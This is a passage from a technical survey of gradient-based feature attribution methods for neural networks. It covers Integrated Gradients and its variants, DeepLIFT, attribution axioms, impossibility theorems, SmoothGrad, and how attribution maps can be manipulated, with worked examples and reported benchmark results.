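The scores then sum to 90% of the change in output. To test them, the researchers removed pixels in order of importance, once starting with the most important and once with the least, and measured the area between the two output curves. Left IG increased this area from IG's 0.249 to 0.284 for Inception-v3, from 0.146 to 0.171 for ResNet-50 and from 0.128 to 0.142 for VGG-19. Its maps also changed 5% to 16% less when the researchers added slight noise to the image.

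Guided IG changes the route. It starts at the baseline and repeats these steps until every pixel has its actual value:

1. Calculate the gradient for every pixel that has not yet reached its actual value.
2. Select the 10% with the smallest gradients, ignoring sign.
3. Move only those pixels towards their actual values, and add each one's gradient times the distance moved to its score.

The method delays changing pixels with steep gradients, because those gradients may shrink in the meantime. Completeness still holds because the path still runs from b to x. The path can pass through unnatural images, so one version of the method adds anchors, which are points where the path must rejoin the straight line. Each step depends on the previous one, so unlike with IG, a computer cannot process all the steps for one image at once.

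Kapishnikov and colleagues first tested Guided IG on closed paths, which run from an image through two random points and back. Averaged over all possible paths, each pixel's score is zero, so any other value counts as error. Guided IG's squared error was between a fifth and just over a quarter of IG's. On ImageNet with an Inception network, it matched people's outlines of the objects better than IG did, scoring 0.712 against 0.655, though this measures plausibility more than faithfulness. A measure of the model's confidence when given only the highlighted regions was 0.499 for IG, 0.516 for Guided IG, and 0.551 for Guided IG with 40 anchors. On retina photographs, Guided IG without anchors matched the annotations much worse than IG, at 0.619 against 0.833, but 20 anchors raised its score to 0.863.

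Integrated Decision Gradients (IDG), by Walker and colleagues, keeps the straight path but multiplies each gradient by the slope of the output at that point:

IDGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∫₀¹ (∂S/∂xᵢ) · (dS/dα) dα

The weight is zero where the output is flat. The algorithm first runs the network at 50 evenly spaced points along the path to find where the output rises. It then places another 50 points mostly in those stretches and calculates the weighted gradients there.

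Walker and colleagues compared the methods on 5,000 ImageNet images. With ResNet-101, the insertion score (higher is better) was 0.498 for IG, 0.535 for Left IG, 0.547 for Guided IG and 0.592 for IDG. The deletion scores (lower is better) were 0.181, 0.148, 0.155 and 0.108, in the same order. A separate comparison suggests that roughly half of IDG's gain came from the weights and the rest from the placement of the points.

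IDG does not satisfy completeness, although Walker and colleagues say it has the same axiomatic properties as IG. Its scores add up to the integral of (dS/dα)² rather than to the change in output. For min(x, 5) at x = 8, the score is 40, eight times the actual change. If the output falls along part of the path, the weight is negative there and reverses the sign of the gradients, so a feature that lowered the output gains a positive contribution. The scores are therefore better for ranking features than for measuring how much each contributed.

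The earlier example f = min(x₁ + x₂, 1) + 5(x₁ − x₂) shows how the repairs can change the attributions. The output rises by 1 over the first half of the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), then stays level.

| Method | Score for x₁ | Score for x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 5.5 | −4.5 | 1 |
| Left IG | 2.7 | −1.8 | 0.9 |
| Guided IG | 5 | −4 | 1 |
| IDG | 6 | −4 | 2 |

The Shapley values are 5.5 and −4.5, the same as the IG scores. Removing x₁ alone lowers the output by 5, so Left IG's score of 2.7 understates its effect. Cutting the path improves the scores only if the gradients on the plateau are mostly noise. The removal tests suggest that this is true of ImageNet classifiers, but it may not hold for other networks.

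### DeepLIFT's single comparison

DeepLIFT, the method of Shrikumar and colleagues, avoids the integral. It compares the network's activations at the actual input with those at a baseline, which they call the reference:

1. Run the network on both inputs and record the change Δ in the value of every unit.
2. For each nonlinear unit, divide the change in its output by the change in its input, Δy/Δz. This ratio, the multiplier, takes the place of the derivative.
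3. Combine the multipliers backwards through the network with the chain rule, using the ordinary weights for linear layers.
4. Multiply the result for each feature by xᵢ − bᵢ.

In the capped function 1 − ReLU(1 − x), moving from x = 0 to x = 2 changes the input of the ReLU from 1 to −1 and its output from 1 to 0. DeepLIFT's multiplier is therefore −1/−2 = 0.5, even though the derivative at x = 2 is zero. The two minus signs in the function cancel, so x gets a score of 0.5 × 2 = 1, the same as with IG. For the threshold function ReLU(x − 10) at x = 10.01, the multiplier is 0.01/10.01, so DeepLIFT gives the correct score of 0.01, while gradient times input gives 10.01. Each calculation needs only one backward pass, and the scores always sum to the change in output.

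This version, the Rescale rule, can still give one feature all the credit for a joint effect. A network can compute min(x₁, x₂) as x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂). With x₁ = 3, x₂ = 1 and a baseline of zero, the Rescale rule and IG both give x₁ a score of 0 and x₂ a score of 1. The Shapley values are ½ each, because the output is zero unless both features are present. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between these answers somewhat subjective.

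Shrikumar and colleagues prefer the equal split, and their RevealCancel rule produces it by treating positive and negative inputs to a unit separately. The ReLU receives +3 from x₁ and −1 from x₂. Adding the +3 first raises the output by 3, and adding it second raises the output by 2, an average of 2.5. Adding the −1 first has no effect, and adding it second lowers the output by 1, an average of −0.5. Subtracting these averages from the direct contributions of x₁ and x₂, which are 3 and 0, leaves 0.5 for each feature.

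On handwritten digits, RevealCancel was better than IG and gradient times input at finding pixels whose removal would turn one digit into another. In simulated DNA, it found cases where two motifs had to be present together, while the other methods sometimes missed one of the motifs. However, using RevealCancel throughout the network added noise. The best results came from using Rescale in the convolutional layers and RevealCancel in the fully connected one. DeepLIFT needs a suitable rule for each kind of operation, and it can produce different scores for two networks that compute the same function in different ways. IG needs only gradients and produces the same scores for both networks.

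### Path methods in 2026

*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) changes the order in which the path restores the picture. The method treats each colour channel of x − b as a matrix and splits it by singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple patterns ordered by size. The path adds the largest patterns first, usually broad shapes, and the fine texture later. At each step, the method multiplies each pixel's gradient by the change in that pixel and adds the result to the pixel's score. With 200 steps, an image took 1.21 seconds, compared with 1.05 for IG.

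The main test compared ten methods by insertion score minus deletion score, across three image datasets and three classifiers. Spectral IG came first in seven of the nine combinations. On ImageNet with ResNet-18, it scored 0.342, compared with 0.312 for Blur IG, 0.251 for Guided IG and 0.159 for IG. Blur IG is an older method whose path runs from a blurred image to the sharp one. Spectral IG also came first with all three ImageNet classifiers in ROAD, a removal test that reduces the information given away by the shape of the removed area, but it beat Blur IG by only 0.008 to 0.024.

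Much of the advantage over IG depends on the baseline. Kim and colleagues repeated the main test with three baselines on 500 images:

| Baseline | IG | Guided IG | Spectral IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.156 | 0.254 | 0.345 |
| Average colour | 0.272 | 0.332 | 0.325 |
| Blurred copy | 0.304 | 0.288 | 0.314 |

Replacing the black baseline with a blurred one almost doubles IG's score, to 0.01 below Spectral IG's. Anyone who already uses IG on photographs can therefore get most of Spectral IG's improvement by changing the baseline.

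The choice of output also mattered. Kim and colleagues explained probabilities, and switching to logits lowered Spectral IG's score in all nine combinations, by 0.129 on average. This seems to conflict with the planted-trigger experiments, where logits did better. Softmax may reduce the plateau's contribution. The test may also give higher scores to explanations of the probability because it tracks the model's confidence.

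Murphy and Shrestha (2026) address a different weakness of the straight path in *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*. They took a function of two variables and moved a small bump in its output around a circle, keeping the bump far from the point they were explaining. The IG scores changed sharply whenever the bump crossed the line from the baseline to that point. Their method, Reveal-IG, replaces each input on the path with a cloud of noisy inputs, which starts wide and narrows around the actual image. This reduces the bump's effect but does not eliminate it.

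On 1,000 ImageNet images, Reveal-IG ranked first or second on every measure for both ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, a transformer. It gained most on tests that use the sign of the scores. One of these tests measures how well the scores for a random set of pixels predict the change in the logit when those pixels are removed. IG scored only 0.02 on this test with ResNet-50, so its signed scores had almost no predictive value there. Reveal-IG used 500 noisy inputs per image, and its scores add up to the change in the average output over those inputs, not the change in the output for the image itself.

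Other variants change the weights on the gradients. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) averages IG over baselines drawn from the path. If the draws are uniform, this is equivalent to multiplying each gradient by α, which gives the most weight to points near the input. Left IG discards these points when the output for an image levels off early. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) also reweights the gradients, and identifies its closest related method as one that reduces noise by weighting contributions by the squared gradient.

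The gains on photographs do not carry over easily to text. Kim and colleagues tested Spectral IG on two collections of film reviews, using three older language models: DistilBERT and two sizes of BERT. At its usual setting, it did worse than IG in three of four comparisons, probably because the largest patterns in a matrix of word vectors do not correspond to the broad meaning of a sentence. IG itself may be a poor choice for large language models. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) found that averaging one of its own gradient scores along a path from zero vectors made the attributions worse and slower to compute. It attributes the drop in quality to the part of the path where the vectors are unlike anything the model saw in training.

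## Which axioms a method satisfies and what they guarantee

Removing pixels and measuring the change in output is an ambiguous test of an attribution, because a surprising result can come from a poor method, a badly behaved model or an altered image unlike anything in the training data. Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of an experiment that distinguished these causes, so they used axioms, which are properties that one can prove or disprove for a method without checking each network separately.

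Aᵢ(x, b, S) is the score that a method gives feature i, where x is the input, b the baseline and S the network's output. T is the output of a second network.

| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | If only feature i differs from the baseline and the output changes, i gets a nonzero score | If xⱼ = bⱼ for all j ≠ i and S(x) ≠ S(b), then Aᵢ(x, b, S) ≠ 0 |
| Unused features | A feature that never affects the output scores zero | If S does not vary with xᵢ, then Aᵢ(x, b, S) = 0 |
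| Implementation invariance | Networks that compute the same function get the same scores | If S(z) = T(z) for all z, then A(x, b, S) = A(x, b, T) |
| Linearity | The scores for a weighted sum of outputs are the weighted sum of the scores | A(x, b, pS + qT) = p·A(x, b, S) + q·A(x, b, T) |
| Completeness | The scores add up to the change in output | Σᵢ Aᵢ(x, b, S) = S(x) − S(b) |
| Symmetry | Interchangeable features with equal values and equal baselines get equal scores | If swapping i and j never changes S, xᵢ = xⱼ and bᵢ = bⱼ, then Aᵢ(x, b, S) = Aⱼ(x, b, S) |

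The sensitivity axiom is a weak requirement because it applies only when a single feature differs from the baseline. Occlusion satisfies it but still gives both features of min(x₁ + x₂, 1) a score of zero at (1, 1). Despite its name, the axiom has little to do with derivatives, and the gradient fails it.

### Which methods pass

| Method | Satisfies | Violates, with a counterexample |
|---|---|---|
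| Gradient | Unused features, implementation invariance, linearity, symmetry | Sensitivity: scores 0 for 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, where the output has risen by 1. Completeness: scores 6 for x² at x = 3, where the output has risen by 9 |
| Gradient times input | The same four | Sensitivity: the same example. Completeness: scores 18 for x² at x = 3 |
| Occlusion, one feature at a time | All except completeness | Completeness: scores 1 and 1 for x₁x₂ at (1, 1), where the output has risen by 1 |
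| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | Sensitivity, linearity, completeness | Implementation invariance, unused features, symmetry: see the two networks below |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), with no share for constants | Usually completeness, if S(b) = 0 | Implementation invariance: the same two networks |
| Integrated gradients (IG) | All six | None |
| Shapley values | All six | None |

The two networks come from Sundararajan and colleagues:

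S = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

T = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The two networks compute the same function. If x₁ is at least 1, both inner expressions equal x₁ − 1 − ReLU(x₂), and if x₁ is smaller, both networks output 0. They output 0 at the baseline (0, 0) and 1 at (3, 1).

In S, the input to the outer ReLU rises from −1 to 1, so DeepLIFT's multiplier there is 1/2. The scores are 3 × 1/2 = 1.5 for x₁ and −1 × 1/2 = −0.5 for x₂. In T, the input to the outer ReLU rises from 0 to 1, so the multiplier is 1. The inner unit ReLU(x₁ − 1) rises by 2 while x₁ rises by 3, so the scores are 2 for x₁ and −1 for x₂. LRP gives the same scores as DeepLIFT for both networks if it divides each unit's score among the weighted inputs and assigns none to the constants. IG gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks.

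Sundararajan and colleagues point out that training could arrive at either set of weights by chance, and that the attributions should not depend on which. The same failure can also make DeepLIFT assign nonzero scores to features that have no effect. A network that computes S − T always outputs 0, but DeepLIFT gives x₁ a score of −0.5 and x₂ a score of 0.5. Measuring x₁ in units three times as large makes both features equal to 1, and DeepLIFT's scores for the same network then violate symmetry too.

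Some repairs to IG no longer satisfy all of its axioms. Integrated Decision Gradients multiplies one slope of the output by another, so doubling the output quadruples the scores, which violates linearity. Guided IG can also violate linearity because its path depends on the model.

*Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* (Lerma and Lucas, 2021) points out that the original proof of IG's completeness fails when the path runs along a kink, where the partial derivatives do not exist. The straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) does this for max(x₁, x₂). Most software sets the derivative of ReLU at 0 to 0, so IG gives all the credit to x₂ if the network computes the maximum as ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂, and all of it to x₁ if the network computes ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + x₁.

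Away from the kink, the scores are well defined but still unstable. IG gives x₁ a score of 1 and x₂ a score of 0 at (1, 0.99), and these scores swap at (0.99, 1). None of the six axioms rules out this jump. Between the same two points, the Shapley values change only from 0.505 and 0.495 to 0.495 and 0.505.

### When different methods give the same scores

Ancona and colleagues showed that several of these methods are variants of one calculation. Each runs the chain rule backwards through the network and multiplies the result by the input, or by its difference from the baseline. They differ in the factor they use at a nonlinear unit, whose output is σ(z) for an input of z:

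- Gradient times input uses the derivative, σ′(z).
- LRP, in its common ε version, uses σ(z)/z.
- DeepLIFT's Rescale rule uses [σ(z) − σ(z_b)]/(z − z_b), where z_b is the unit's input at the baseline.

For ReLU, σ(z)/z is 1 when z is positive and 0 when z is negative, the same as the derivative. This version of LRP, which assigns some relevance to the bias terms, therefore equals gradient times input on a ReLU network. If the network also has no bias terms and the baseline is zero, DeepLIFT and IG also equal gradient times input. Scaling the input to such a network scales every unit by the same factor, so the gradient is constant along the path from the baseline to the input.

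On ReLU networks, these methods disagree because of the constants inside the units, which also create the caps and thresholds that make plain gradients misleading. When the methods agree on a network with few or small constants, they don't independently confirm each other, because they all do nearly the same calculation. Sarpong and Commey also note that the Rescale rule approaches IG when applied over many small steps instead of one large one.

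### The claim that integrated gradients is unique

Sundararajan and colleagues argued for IG by claiming that only path methods, which add up gradients along some path from the baseline to the input, satisfy implementation invariance, linearity, completeness and the unused-features axiom. They also claimed that the straight line, which IG uses, is the only single path that satisfies symmetry as well. They acknowledged that averages over several paths can satisfy all five axioms too. Shapley values, for example, average over all the paths that switch features one at a time. They objected to such averages partly because of the computation required. For an image of 100 by 100 pixels, switching the pixels in a single order takes 10,000 runs of the network.

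Both steps have gaps. The first relied on a theorem about dividing a project's cost among its participants, where more demand never lowers the total cost and nobody pays a negative share. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) showed that the claim is false for networks, whose outputs can fall when inputs increase.

Their counterexample is a path that doubles back. For example, with S = x₁x₂, the path could go once around the square, from (0, 0) through (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1) back to (0, 0), and then through (1, 0) to (1, 1). The output falls by 1 when x₁ returns to 0 while x₂ is 1, and rises by 1 both times x₂ increases while x₁ is 1, so the scores are −1 for x₁ and 2 for x₂. The method satisfies all four axioms but gives x₁ a negative score, even though raising x₁ never lowers the output anywhere in the square.

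Lundstrom and colleagues exclude such paths with another axiom, non-decreasing positivity, which requires that no score be negative if the output never falls as features move from their baselines towards their actual values. For smooth functions, the methods that satisfy this axiom along with completeness, linearity and the unused-features axiom are exactly the averages of path methods whose paths never reverse the direction of any feature. The result extends to ReLU networks if the paths do not run along kinks. IG and Shapley values belong to this family.

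The second step fails because symmetry does not constrain features with different values. Lerma and Lucas constructed paths that are straight when two features have the same value and the same baseline, and curved otherwise. They called their example artificial and saw no reason to stop using straight lines.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, closed this gap with affine scale invariance. Converting a temperature from Fahrenheit to Celsius should not change any score, provided that the input, the baseline and the model all change together. If U is the conversion and U⁻¹ reverses it, then

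A(x, b, S) = A(U(x), U(b), S ∘ U⁻¹)

where S ∘ U⁻¹ is the model that first converts its input back to the old units. The plain gradient fails, since an effect per degree Celsius is 1.8 times the effect per degree Fahrenheit. Among methods that use a single path without doubling back, only IG satisfies both this axiom and symmetry.

Whether the extra axioms are desirable depends on the question. One of the paper's other proofs starts from how a method should divide credit for a product among its features. For S = x₁¹⁰⁰x₂, with both features equal to 2 and a baseline of zero, IG gives x₁ 100/101 of the output because x₁ appears 100 times in the product. The Shapley values are equal because setting either feature to zero makes the output zero. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn find IG's split more equitable here, but doubt that any one method is best for every purpose.

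### Shifting the input and the baseline

*The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues, 2017) proposed a further axiom, input invariance. It requires the scores to stay the same when a constant is added to every input and the first layer is adjusted to keep the network's output unchanged.

For a unit that computes w·x + c, replacing x with x + m and the constant c with c − w·m leaves the result unchanged:

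w·(x + m) + c − w·m = w·x + c

Suppose a model takes two pixels, coded from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and outputs 2x₁ + 3x₂. For a white pixel next to a black one, the input is (1, 0) and the output is 2. If black is instead coded as −1 and white as 0, the same picture becomes (0, −1), the equivalent model is 2x₁ + 3x₂ + 5, and the output is still 2.

| Method | Scores with the 0 to 1 code | Scores with the −1 to 0 code |
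|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2 and 3 | 2 and 3 |
| Gradient times input | 2 and 0 | 0 and −3 |
| IG, baseline of zeros | 2 and 0 | 0 and −3 |
| IG, black baseline | 2 and 0 | 2 and 0 |

Kindermans and colleagues found the same result in a three-layer network that classified handwritten digits with 98.3% accuracy. Gradients and IG with a black baseline produced identical maps under both codes, while gradient times input, LRP and IG with a baseline of zeros did not. When they used an image of a checkered box as the constant, the checkered pattern appeared in the maps from IG with either baseline. They also used a drawing of a cat to design a shift that made gradient times input produce a misleading map.

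The best defense of IG is that the baseline has to shift with the input. In the second encoding, a vector of zeros is a white image, so using it as the baseline compares the picture with white rather than black. After the checkered shift, a uniformly black baseline corresponds to a patterned image in the original encoding. Adding the same pattern to the baseline leaves x − b and all the gradients on the path unchanged, so the scores stay the same. This is affine scale invariance where the conversion is a shift, and IG satisfies it for any constant shift.

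The failure therefore comes from a habit, such as always using zeros as the baseline, and not from the IG formula. This habit is a common source of error because many image models first subtract an average colour from each picture, so zeros represent that colour instead of black. Gradient times input cannot avoid the problem by changing the baseline, because its baseline is always zero in whatever encoding the model uses.

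### Why complete and linear methods can do no better than guessing

Many users want to know what would happen if a feature changed a little, which the axioms do not address. A loan applicant may ask whether a higher credit score would help, and an auditor may ask whether a watermark on an X-ray affects a diagnosis. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that IG and Shapley values can be useless for such questions.

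In a model with one feature, completeness alone fixes the score at S(x) − S(b). Each of these models has x = 1 and a baseline of 0:

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Score | Change if x rises to 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 1 | 1 | +0.1 |
| min(x, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| min(3x, 2 − x) | 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.1 |
| min(x, 10x − 4) | −4 | 1 | 5 | +0.1 |

A feature can score 1 whether the output would rise, stay level or fall if x increased. The first and last models behave identically near x = 1 but have different scores because their outputs differ at the baseline.

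The theorem extends this to any number of features. Its version of linearity concerns models without interactions, S(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …, and requires each feature to get the score it would have if its own function were the whole model. Together with completeness, this fixes the score of feature j at fⱼ(xⱼ) − fⱼ(bⱼ). The theorem has two assumptions:

- The baseline lies outside the range of values that the question is about. If there are many baselines, some of them must.
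- The possible models include every function that behaves in a given way near the input and consists of flat or sloping straight pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

The proof takes any two behaviours near the input, such as rising and falling, and any number φ. It builds one model with each behaviour, and chooses the slopes farther from the input so that both models give the feature a score of φ. No rule for interpreting the score can tell the two models apart. If a rule recognises the first behaviour with probability p and the second with probability q, each measured on the model where the rule does worst, then p + q ≤ 1, which is no better than tossing a coin.

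The axioms are compatible, since IG satisfies them all, though Sarpong and Commey's summary of the theorem suggests that they contradict one another. The theorem also does not imply that IG misleads on every network. A user who knows that a model is nearly linear can infer its behaviour from the scores, and for sufficiently small changes the plain gradient gives the right answer for any differentiable model.

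Being a worst-case result, the theorem leaves open how often trained networks cause trouble. A calculation for simple curves of the form axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a normal distribution, put the share of cases where the sign of the score disagrees with the slope at between a quarter and a half. (The proof needs baselines that average zero, which the proposition does not mention.)

The experiments covered five tabular datasets, including credit approvals and wine origins, and three datasets of small images. For each dataset, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks and compared the attribution scores for 20 examples with how the output changed when they moved one feature by up to 10% of its range. They used the scores to predict whether raising or lowering the feature would increase the output more, and to identify features to which the output was unusually sensitive.

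IG and SHAP, a popular method for estimating Shapley values, did about as well as guessing in almost every test. On tabular data, plain gradients and two other methods that use only nearby inputs sometimes did much better. On images, every method did about as well as guessing. The image result matters less in practice, because each test changed a single pixel, and few people use a heatmap to predict the effect of one pixel. The tabular tests are closer to real use. Bilodeau and colleagues cite an analysis of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero as proof that an eligibility rule had no effect on survival. The theorem shows that this inference is invalid in general.

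### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues propose defining the question and then running the model on inputs chosen to answer it. For the applicant's question, this means running the model a few times with different credit scores. The auditor can erase the watermark and compare the model's diagnoses with and without it.

A guarantee for every possible change within a range needs more runs and a limit on how steep the model can be. Suppose the output changes by at most L per unit of the feature, and the auditor wants to detect any effect of at least ε within a range of length δ. An effect that peaks inside the range must extend over a stretch at least 2ε/L long, so n random queries detect it with a probability of at least

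1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five queries find the effect 92% of the time. If the effect peaks at the very end of the range, the stretch is half as long and it takes eleven queries to pass 90%. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that can vary independently. For ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 queries. Narrower questions avoid this growth. For example, testing the effect of erasing the whole watermark takes one extra query, however many pixels it has.

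*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for individual features cannot capture some very simple functions that depend on a single group of correlated features, and recommends scoring each such group as a unit. In *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, Chaszczewicz (2023) argues that saliency methods lack guarantees for the tasks people use them for.

### What a user may conclude from the axioms

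If a method satisfies completeness, a user who states the baseline and output can say that a group of pixels accounts for 60% of the rise in a logit. If the method also satisfies implementation invariance, the figure is the same for any network that computes the same function. Neither property shows that 60% is the only defensible figure, since IG and Shapley values satisfy the same six axioms and can divide the same total differently.

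For this reason, Sarpong and Commey (2026) consider it usually ill-posed to ask which of two methods is correct. Their taxonomy classifies methods by five choices: how to represent a missing feature, which baseline to use, which path to follow, which altered inputs to sample and which quantity to pass backwards through the network. Each method makes at least one of these choices, but not all five. The choices have a large effect in practice. In one comparison they cite, of six methods on four tasks, the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They ask researchers to report the choices along with the heatmap.

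The axioms also apply to one trained model at a time, so they do not make a ranking reliable across retraining. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete (ordering every pair of features) when features are collinear, meaning that they carry nearly the same information. If a lender records both monthly and annual income, one trained model may rely on the first and an equally accurate one on the second, so a faithful ranking has to change between them. A lender that retrains its model every month could therefore give the same applicant a different main reason for refusal each time, even if the attribution method satisfies all six axioms.

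## Gradients that are noisy, arbitrary or manipulated

Gradients are too small on a plateau, but they can also be large for a feature that barely affects the output. For example, if S = x₁ + 0.0001·sin(10,000·x₂), changing x₂ changes the output by at most 0.0002. Yet at x₂ = 0 both derivatives equal 1, so a saliency map shows the two features as equally important.

### Why similar images can have different gradients

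As long as the same units in a ReLU network stay active, with outputs above 0, the network is a linear function and its gradient is constant. When a small change to the input switches a unit on or off, the gradient jumps, even though the output changes continuously.

In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) gradually added imperceptible noise to a photograph and tracked the derivatives for a single pixel. The network classified every version correctly, but the pixel's derivatives fluctuated widely, even relative to the largest derivative in the image.

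Gradients become noisier with depth, at least before training. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) calculated the gradients of untrained networks that take a single number as input, at 256 evenly spaced points. With one hidden layer, neighbouring points had similar gradients. With 24 layers, the gradients resembled white noise, so the gradient at one point was almost useless for predicting the gradient at the next.

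Their explanation counts paths through the network. The gradient is a sum over all paths from input to output, and a path contributes only if every unit on it is active. Balduzzi and colleagues assume that an input activates half the units in each layer and that two inputs both activate a quarter of them. After L layers, a share (1/2)ᴸ of the paths is active for one input and (1/4)ᴸ for both. The correlation between the two gradients is the ratio of these shares:

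(1/4)ᴸ / (1/2)ᴸ = 1/2ᴸ

For ten layers, the correlation is about 0.001. Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, slow the decline. When they are combined with batch normalization, which rescales the activations, the correlation falls roughly as 1/√L, to about 0.1 at 100 layers.

These formulas probably overstate the problem for saliency maps. They describe networks with random weights, and Balduzzi and colleagues expected training to reduce the shattering. Two nearly identical images also activate mostly the same units, so they share more paths than the formulas assume.

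Transformers may also have an imbalance in how gradients flow backwards through the network. *LibraGrad* (2024) traces unfaithful maps in vision transformers to this imbalance, and correcting it improved all the gradient-based methods in tests on eight architectures.

### Averaging over noisy copies

Smilkov and colleagues' remedy, SmoothGrad, averages the gradients of n noisy copies of the input:

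SGᵢ = (1/n) · Σₖ ∂S(x + εₖ)/∂xᵢ

The noise εₖ added to each copy of the image is drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. In the SmoothGrad experiments, a σ of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values usually worked well, and using more than 50 copies hardly changed the maps.

With enough copies, SmoothGrad gives the gradient of the average output over the noisy inputs, so it measures the sensitivities of a blurred version of the network. In the first example, the derivative for x₂ varies between −1 and 1, so its average is close to zero, with a typical error of 0.1 for 50 copies, while the score for x₁ stays at 1. Averaging also smooths the jump in the earlier example, ReLU(x − 10). The plain gradient is 0 at x = 9.99 and 1 at x = 10.01, but SmoothGrad with σ = 1 gives 0.496 and 0.504. SmoothGrad helps little on a plateau wider than the noise. For min(x, 5)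 at x = 8, the same noise gives a score of only 0.001.

The scattered pixels that averaging removes from a noisy map could be central to the network's decision, as Smilkov and colleagues acknowledge. Their evidence that SmoothGrad is better came from looking at maps for 200 images, which tests how plausible the maps look. SmoothGrad also hides the sharp local sensitivities that matter to someone trying to fool a classifier.

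The noise SmoothGrad adds also produces invalid images. A white pixel already has the maximum value, so half of the noisy copies push it out of range. *AdaptGrad* (2024) identifies such samples as a source of noise in SmoothGrad's maps and reports that they make up as much as 12.62% of all samples.

SmoothGrad still does well in recent comparisons with the plain gradient. In a benchmark in *Playing the network backward* (2026), it roughly halved the largest change in a map under small changes to the image, from 1.448 to 0.735. It also raised the score from 0.556 to 0.789 on a test of whether the map's peak falls on the object. Scores on tests that remove pixels improved by only 4% to 13%, so the maps gained more in stability and plausibility than in faithfulness. *GrAInS* (2025) compared gradients, SmoothGrad and IG on language models and models that combine images with text, and found IG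 the most reliable.

### Adding the same function to every logit

Averaging cannot remove a misleading gradient that is the same at every nearby point. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, showed that the gradient of a single logit can contain an arbitrary component of this kind. Let g(x) be any function of the input, and add it to every logit. The factor exp(g) then cancels in the softmax:

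exp(S_c + g) / Σₖ exp(Sₖ + g) = exp(g)·exp(S_c) / [exp(g)·Σₖ exp(Sₖ)] = P_c

No probability changes for any input, but the gradient of every logit does:

∂(S_c + g)/∂xᵢ = ∂S_c/∂xᵢ + ∂g/∂xᵢ

Suppose a two-class network has the logits S₁ = 3x₁ and S₂ = x₁, and x₂ is a background pixel that it ignores. Adding g = 10x₂ − 3x₁ to both logits gives a second network:

| | Original network | After adding g |
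|---|---|---|
| S₁ | 3x₁ | 10x₂ |
| S₂ | x₁ | 10x₂ − 2x₁ |
| Probability of class 1 at (1, 1) | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Gradient of S₁ for x₁ and x₂ | 3 and 0 | 0 and 10 |
| Gradient of S₁ − S₂ for x₁ and x₂ | 2 and 0 | 2 and 0 |

The two networks make identical predictions, but a map of the second network's S₁ highlights only the pixel that has no effect on those predictions. SmoothGrad and IG with a baseline of zero also highlight only that pixel. The gradient of the logit gap is unaffected because g cancels, and the gradients of probabilities and log-probabilities are unaffected too.

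*Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy* (2026) finds the same redundancy in class activation maps (heatmaps built from a network's internal feature maps) and removes it by contrasting classes. For language models, *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) applies six attribution methods to the difference between two possible next tokens.

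Some changes to the model can still manipulate the gradient of the logit gap. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) shows that someone can freely choose a model's derivatives in directions in which real data never vary. For example, if a corner pixel is black (0) in every real image, adding 10 times its value to only one logit leaves all predictions on real images unchanged but changes the gap's gradient at that pixel by 10.

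Perturbation methods have a similar weakness. Sarpong and Commey describe an attack on SHAP and on LIME, which fits a simple model to the outputs for many altered inputs. An attacker can train a model that discriminates on real data but not on the unnatural inputs these methods create, so the explanations make the model look fair.

### Why trained networks still give meaningful maps

If the gradient of a logit can be anything, it is surprising that people can recognise the object in maps from ordinary networks. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest this is because the logits also encode what each class looks like. Dividing exp(S_c(x)) by a suitable constant turns it into a joint probability density over images and classes, from which Bayes' rule recovers the usual softmax probabilities. If all classes are equally common, the gradient of S_c then shows which changes would make the image more typical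 of class c. A map for "dog" could therefore outline the whole dog even if the network uses only the ears to distinguish dogs from cats.

They tested this idea with an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They trained one version to bring its implied density closer to the data and another to make the match worse. To see what each network had learned, they generated images by following its gradients and labelled them with a separate classifier. The classifier recognised the intended class in 72.75% of the images from the first version, 59.47% from the ordinary network and 16.40% from the second version. The first version's gradients were also better at finding pixels that could be replaced without reducing accuracy. They outperformed the ordinary network's own gradients even when the ordinary network was being tested.

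The evidence for the account is incomplete. A network trained to have small gradients scored 80.07% in the labelling test, although nothing in its training aimed at a better density. The ordinary network also assigned higher densities to noisy images than to real ones, so its density matched the data poorly. Srinivas and Fleuret leave open why ordinary training would produce any match. They advise against using the gradients of single logits and recommend tracking probabilities or accuracy instead of logits in removal tests.

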